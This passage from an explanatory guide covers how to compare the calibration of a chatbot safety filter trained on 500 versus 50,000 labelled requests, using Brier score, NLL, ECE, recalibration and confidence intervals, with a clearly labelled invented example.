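The team with 600 requests could combine these methods. It would run five-fold cross-validation, fit Platt scaling to the 600 out-of-fold predictions, and then train the final filter on all 600 requests. To estimate how well this works, it would repeat the whole procedure inside an outer loop of five folds. That takes 36 training runs, which is easy for a logistic regression but may be impractical for a fine-tuned language model. If so, the team could leave the language model unchanged and train only a small classifier on its outputs, which would make 36 runs practical.

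## How should a classifier trained on little data be compared with one trained on a lot?

Suppose the developers of the chatbot filter train one version on 500 labelled requests and another on 50,000, and want to know how much the extra labels improved its probabilities. They can't measure this by comparing a score from each version's own test report, because the tests usually differ too.

### Comparisons that mislead

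If each filter has its own test set, the difference in scores depends partly on the test cases. One set may contain more ambiguous requests, which raise the Brier score and NLL of even a perfect filter, and a smaller set tends to give a higher ECE by chance. Test cases can also differ in less obvious ways. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained language models to state their confidence in their answers. They discarded malformed answers and those stuck in a loop before scoring, so the scores of different models cover slightly different answers. This could favour a model that breaks down on the hardest questions.

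Different base rates cause a similar problem, since even a forecaster with no skill gets a much lower Brier score when harmful requests are rare. The base rate of the training data also matters, because a small training set is often hand-picked and balanced, while a large one may come from ordinary traffic. The balancing would then make the small-data filter overstate the probability of harm, and its developers might wrongly blame the shortage of data.

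Comparing scores reported under different conventions can reverse a ranking. A filter with a Brier score of 0.100 on the 0-to-1 scale scores 0.200 on Brier's original scale, so it can look worse than a filter that scores 0.160 on the 0-to-1 scale. ECEs also aren't comparable if they are computed with different bins, or if one is for the top class and the other is for each class.

A single training run of each version is weak evidence unless the difference is large. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) measured how much results vary on five tasks and used these measurements to simulate comparisons between two learning methods. When they compared one run of each and counted a method as better if it won by a typical published margin, they found a difference in about 10% of the cases where there was none and missed about 75%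 of the differences they considered meaningful. One run of each may be enough to detect the effect of a hundredfold increase in training data, but it may miss the effect of an increase from 5,000 to 10,000 examples.

ECE alone can rank the worse filter first when the two differ in accuracy. Suppose the small-data filter is right 65% of the time and always 65% confident, while the large-data filter is right 95% of the time with an average confidence of 97%. The top-class calibration error is zero for the first and at least 0.02 for the second, but few people would choose the first.

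Researchers disagree about another common measure, the AUC for using a model's confidence to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Finlay and colleagues report it for every model. *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues, 2020) argues that it can't be used to compare models, because each model makes different mistakes and the AUC therefore measures performance on a different problem for each. For example, the large-data filter might make mistakes only on ambiguous requests, and those mistakes would be hard to tell from its correct answers. Its AUC could then be lower than the small-data filter's even if its probabilities were better on every request. The objection doesn't apply to the AUC for telling harmful requests from harmless ones, since those labels are the same for both filters.

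### A procedure

A fairer comparison takes six steps:

1. Before any training, set aside one test set that represents the requests the filter will receive. Use it for every filter.
2. Choose several training sizes, such as 500, 1,600, 5,000, 16,000 and 50,000. Draw several training subsets of each size and train a filter on each with a new random seed.
3. Compute the Brier score and NLL of every filter. For each pair of filters, subtract their losses request by request, and report the average difference with a confidence interval.
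4. Estimate calibration error with one method chosen in advance, and report each filter's chance level beside it.
5. Recalibrate all the filters by the same method on the same held-out requests, and score them again.
6. Plot the scores before and after recalibration against training size on a logarithmic scale, with one point for each training run.

The training sets being compared should differ only in size. Ulmer and colleagues drew their smaller training sets to preserve the class proportions and sentence lengths of the full set. Developers should also choose the regularization and the length of training separately for each size. Any labels they use for those choices should count towards that size, because a team with only 500 labels would have to use some of them to make the same choices.

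Each filter needs its own chance level in step 4, because more training data usually makes a filter more confident, which lowers the ECE it would show by chance.

The gap between the plot's two scores at each size estimates how much of the loss comes from poor calibration. If the recalibrated score is still falling at 50,000 requests, more labels would probably help. If it has levelled off, the developers may need a different model or better inputs.

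### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that the test set contains 2,000 requests, half of them harmful, and that the developers somehow know exactly how each Brier score splits into calibration and refinement error.

| | Trained on 500 | Trained on 50,000 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.160 | 0.100 | 0.060 |
| Calibration error | 0.020 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
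| Refinement error | 0.140 | 0.096 | 0.044 |

The calibration terms correspond to typical gaps between predicted probability and observed frequency of about 14 and 6 percentage points. Perfect recalibration of both filters would remove these terms and leave scores of 0.140 and 0.096, closing 0.016 of the 0.060 difference, or about a quarter. The other 0.044 would remain because the small-data filter is worse at telling requests apart, and adjusting its probabilities cannot change that. More labels or a better design, such as a classifier on top of a pretrained text encoder, could reduce that part.

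If the developers recalibrated only the small-data filter, its score would fall to 0.140 and the difference to 0.040. That may be worth doing even if they also plan to collect more labels.

In practice, developers would have to estimate the split from how much recalibration lowers each score on new cases. Berta and colleagues explain that this tends to understate the calibration part, because a fitted recalibration function is never quite the best possible. For example, if the recalibrated scores were 0.143 and 0.097, developers would attribute 0.014 of the difference to calibration and 0.046 to refinement. The reductions in score are averages over individual requests, so developers can compute a confidence interval for the calibration part in the same way as for the whole difference.

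### Variation between test samples

Testing both filters on the same requests makes the difference between them more precise, because both tend to do badly on the same ambiguous requests. If s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of their losses and r is the correlation between the losses, the standard error of the mean difference over n shared requests is

√[(s₁² + s₂² − 2r s₁s₂)/n]

Suppose the two filters' scores on individual requests have standard deviations of 0.25 and 0.20 and a correlation of 0.7. With 2,000 shared requests, the standard error of the difference in mean scores is 0.0040, and its 95% interval runs from 0.052 to 0.068. With a separate set of 2,000 requests for each filter, the correlation term disappears and the interval widens to 0.046 to 0.074. The developers would need about three times as many requests in each set to match the precision of the shared test. With only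 200 shared requests, the interval would be 0.035 to 0.085.

### Variation between training samples

The paired interval applies only to these two filters. It suits developers deciding which of the two to install, but it is too narrow for estimating how much 50,000 labels improve on 500, because another sample of 500 would have produced a different filter. *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance* (2024) separates the first question, which evaluates a fitted model, from the second, which evaluates the algorithm that produced it. It credits Nadeau and Bengio with showing in 2003 that ignoring the randomness of the training set can invalidate conclusions about the algorithm. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) warns that this randomness matters most when training sets are small.

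To measure this variation, developers can keep the test set fixed and change the training subset. Suppose five filters trained on different sets of 500 requests have Brier scores of 0.148, 0.155, 0.158, 0.165 and 0.174. Their mean is 0.160 and their standard deviation is 0.010. If the filters trained on 50,000 requests hardly vary, the squared standard error of the average difference is roughly

(training variance)/(number of training subsets) + (test variance)/(number of test requests)

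The first term gives a standard error of 0.0044 and the second gives 0.0040, which combine to 0.0060. The interval for the benefit of the extra data is then about 0.048 to 0.072, or somewhat wider because the spread is estimated roughly, from only five filters. Testing on a million requests would still leave a standard error of 0.0044, but training on 20 subsets instead of five would halve that error.

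Changing only the random seed isn't a substitute for drawing new training data. Bouthillier and colleagues repeated training 200 times for each source of variation. Results varied most when they resampled the data, and generally less than half as much when they changed the network's starting weights. Averaging up to 100 runs that differed only in their starting weights was at best about as precise as averaging two fully independent runs, because the runs shared everything else. *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022) also found that results varied much more with the data seed than with the model seed.

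Neither study isolates the effect of the training sample, because resampling the data also changed the test cases. In Bouthillier and colleagues' classification tasks, the limited size of the test set alone would produce about as much variation as was observed. The training sample may therefore have mattered little in those tasks, but this doesn't show that it matters little with 500 examples.

Variation between training runs is hard to measure at the largest training size. Developers with 50,000 labelled requests can draw 100 non-overlapping subsets of 500 but only one set of 50,000. Runs on the full set can differ only in their seeds, so their results will vary too little. Training on two separate halves of 25,000 gives a rough idea of how much variation is missing.

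Choosing the settings afresh for every run is ideal but takes a lot of computation. Bouthillier and colleagues needed 1,070 hours to do this for 100 runs, and 21 hours when they chose the settings once and varied everything else. They recommend the faster approach, and suggest judging by how often one method beats the other on the same data splits. In their simulations, requiring a win rate of about 75% gave a false alarm rate of roughly 5% and missed about 30% of the meaningful differences.

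### Should both filters be recalibrated first?

Ashukha and colleagues argue that NLL comparisons are valid only after temperature scaling. Training leaves a network with an arbitrary and often poor temperature, which can be corrected by fitting a single number. Without that correction, they say, the ranking of methods can be arbitrary.

For an ensemble of ImageNet classifiers, averaging the predictions over several altered copies of each test image appeared to worsen NLL, but improved it after temperature scaling. Scaling also removed much of the apparent advantage of several Bayesian methods over ordinary networks.

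One procedure for comparing the two classifiers needs no separate calibration set. It splits the test set in half at random, fits the temperature on each half and uses it to score the other half. It repeats this five times with new splits and averages the results. Each model is then compared at close to its own best temperature, and no case is scored with a temperature fitted to it.

A network that is better calibrated than another after training won't necessarily be better calibrated after temperature scaling. *A Benchmark Study on Calibration* (Tao, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) evaluated 117,702 neural networks and found that, on CIFAR-10, their ranking by ECE before temperature scaling was almost uncorrelated with their ranking afterwards.

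The argument is particularly strong for comparisons of training size. Much of the overconfidence caused by scarce data comes from weights that are too large, which a temperature can partly correct. Developers who compare only the uncorrected filters could pay for thousands of labels to fix a problem that a few hundred would fix.

The main argument against comparing classifiers after recalibration is that users receive whatever probabilities the deployed classifier produces. If its developers don't recalibrate it, a doctor or moderator who relies on its probabilities is exposed to its full calibration error, and a score for a recalibrated version doesn't measure the probabilities they use.

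Giving both filters the same amount of recalibration data can also give the small-data filter an unrealistic advantage. If its developers had 1,000 labelled requests for recalibration, they could have trained on 1,500 instead of 500. It therefore makes sense to also test a version that they recalibrate using only their own 500 labels, through cross-validation.

The correction may also fail once the filter is in use. *BAS* (2026) recalibrated the stated confidence of five language models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. ECE typically fell from between 60% and 90% to a few percent, and in a test with one of the models, small validation sets were enough for most of the improvement. But according to the paper, the benefit in practice depends on how well the validation data match the cases the model is used on.

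Developers should report both comparisons, because the uncorrected scores show which filter is better to install as it is, and the recalibrated scores show how much the extra training data improved a filter's ability to tell requests apart. If recalibration helps the small-data filter a lot, the developers should normally install the correction with the filter.

### Reading the results

The table lists patterns that can appear in such a comparison. "Equal" means the confidence interval for the difference is narrow and includes zero.

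| Result | Likely explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Equal ECE, unequal Brier scores | One filter tells cases apart better | Scores after recalibration |
| Equal Brier scores, unequal ECE | The filter with the higher ECE makes up for it by telling cases apart better | Whether it wins after recalibration |
| Better Brier score, worse NLL | A few very confident mistakes | The largest losses and the clipping value |
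| Better accuracy, worse Brier score and NLL | Miscalibration, often overconfidence | Calibration slope |
| Difference nearly disappears after recalibration | Both filters tell cases apart about equally well | Whether more labels are worth buying |
| Difference grows after recalibration | The large-data filter was the worse calibrated | Whether its training data were balanced or weighted |
| Both ECEs close to their chance levels | The test can't rank the filters' calibration | Average prediction, or a larger test set |

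In Finlay and colleagues' results on mathematics problems, two versions of a 30-billion-parameter model had nearly equal ECEs, 0.023 and 0.022, but Brier scores of 0.143 and 0.115. The first version was right 82.8% of the time, and always stating 82.8% confidence would have given a Brier score of 0.142. Its stated confidence was therefore no more useful than its overall accuracy.

Chidambaram and Ge give an extreme example of a better Brier score with a worse NLL. Their ImageNet classifier, recalibrated by isotonic regression, had a Brier score of 0.241 but an infinite NLL, because it gave some true classes a probability of zero. Their constant-confidence version had a worse Brier score but a finite NLL, so someone who looked only at NLL would have chosen it. Preventing the isotonic version from assigning zero probabilities would be better than discarding it.

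### Where the training data ran out

A filter can score well on familiar requests and still be confidently wrong about unfamiliar ones. All three measures average over the test cases, so requests that are rare in the test set hardly affect them and requests that are absent don't affect them at all.

In the invented example, suppose 5% of the test requests are of kinds that never appeared among the 500 training requests. The small-data filter could have a Brier score of 0.40 on those and 0.147 on the rest, which still averages 0.160. Answering 50% to every unfamiliar request would have scored 0.25 on them. The filter is worse than an uninformed guess on these requests, but this can't be seen from its overall score.

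The model with the lower ECE on familiar data can have the higher ECE on unfamiliar data. Finlay and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems in two ways. On similar problems, the first method gave a slightly lower ECE than the second (0.024 against 0.028). On SimpleQA, where both models were right only about 5% of the time, the first method gave a much higher ECE (0.529 against 0.296).

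Ovadia and colleagues found a similar reversal with networks trained on handwritten digits. The network trained by variational inference was the least accurate on ordinary digits but had by far the best Brier score on strongly rotated or shifted ones. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, temperature scaling gave a low ECE on mildly distorted images, but the ECE rose sharply with stronger distortion. A temperature fitted to familiar images corrects the average overconfidence on those images, and the overconfidence on unfamiliar images may be much greater.

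Ovadia and colleagues also showed pictures of letters to the networks trained on digits. With most of the methods, the networks still made confident predictions, although no digit could be the right answer. The Brier score, NLL and ECE all need a true class, so they can't be computed for these pictures. The researchers examined the distribution of confidence instead.

Developers of the chatbot filter can test for this problem by leaving one kind of request, such as questions about weapons, out of the training data and scoring the filter separately on those requests. The requests still have correct labels, so the Brier score and NLL can still be used. If the filter's confidence reflected the gap in its training data, its predicted probabilities would move closer to 50% on the requests it could no longer classify well.

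Kinds of request that are missing from the small-data filter's 500 training examples may be common among the large-data filter's 50,000, so requests that test the small-data filter's limits may be easy for the large-data filter. Testing the large-data filter's limits takes requests from outside its own training data, such as those from a later month or in another language. The large-data filter may not do better on these requests, despite its extra training data. In Ulmer and colleagues' Danish experiment, the pretrained models' uncertainty on tweets was most informative after the least training data.
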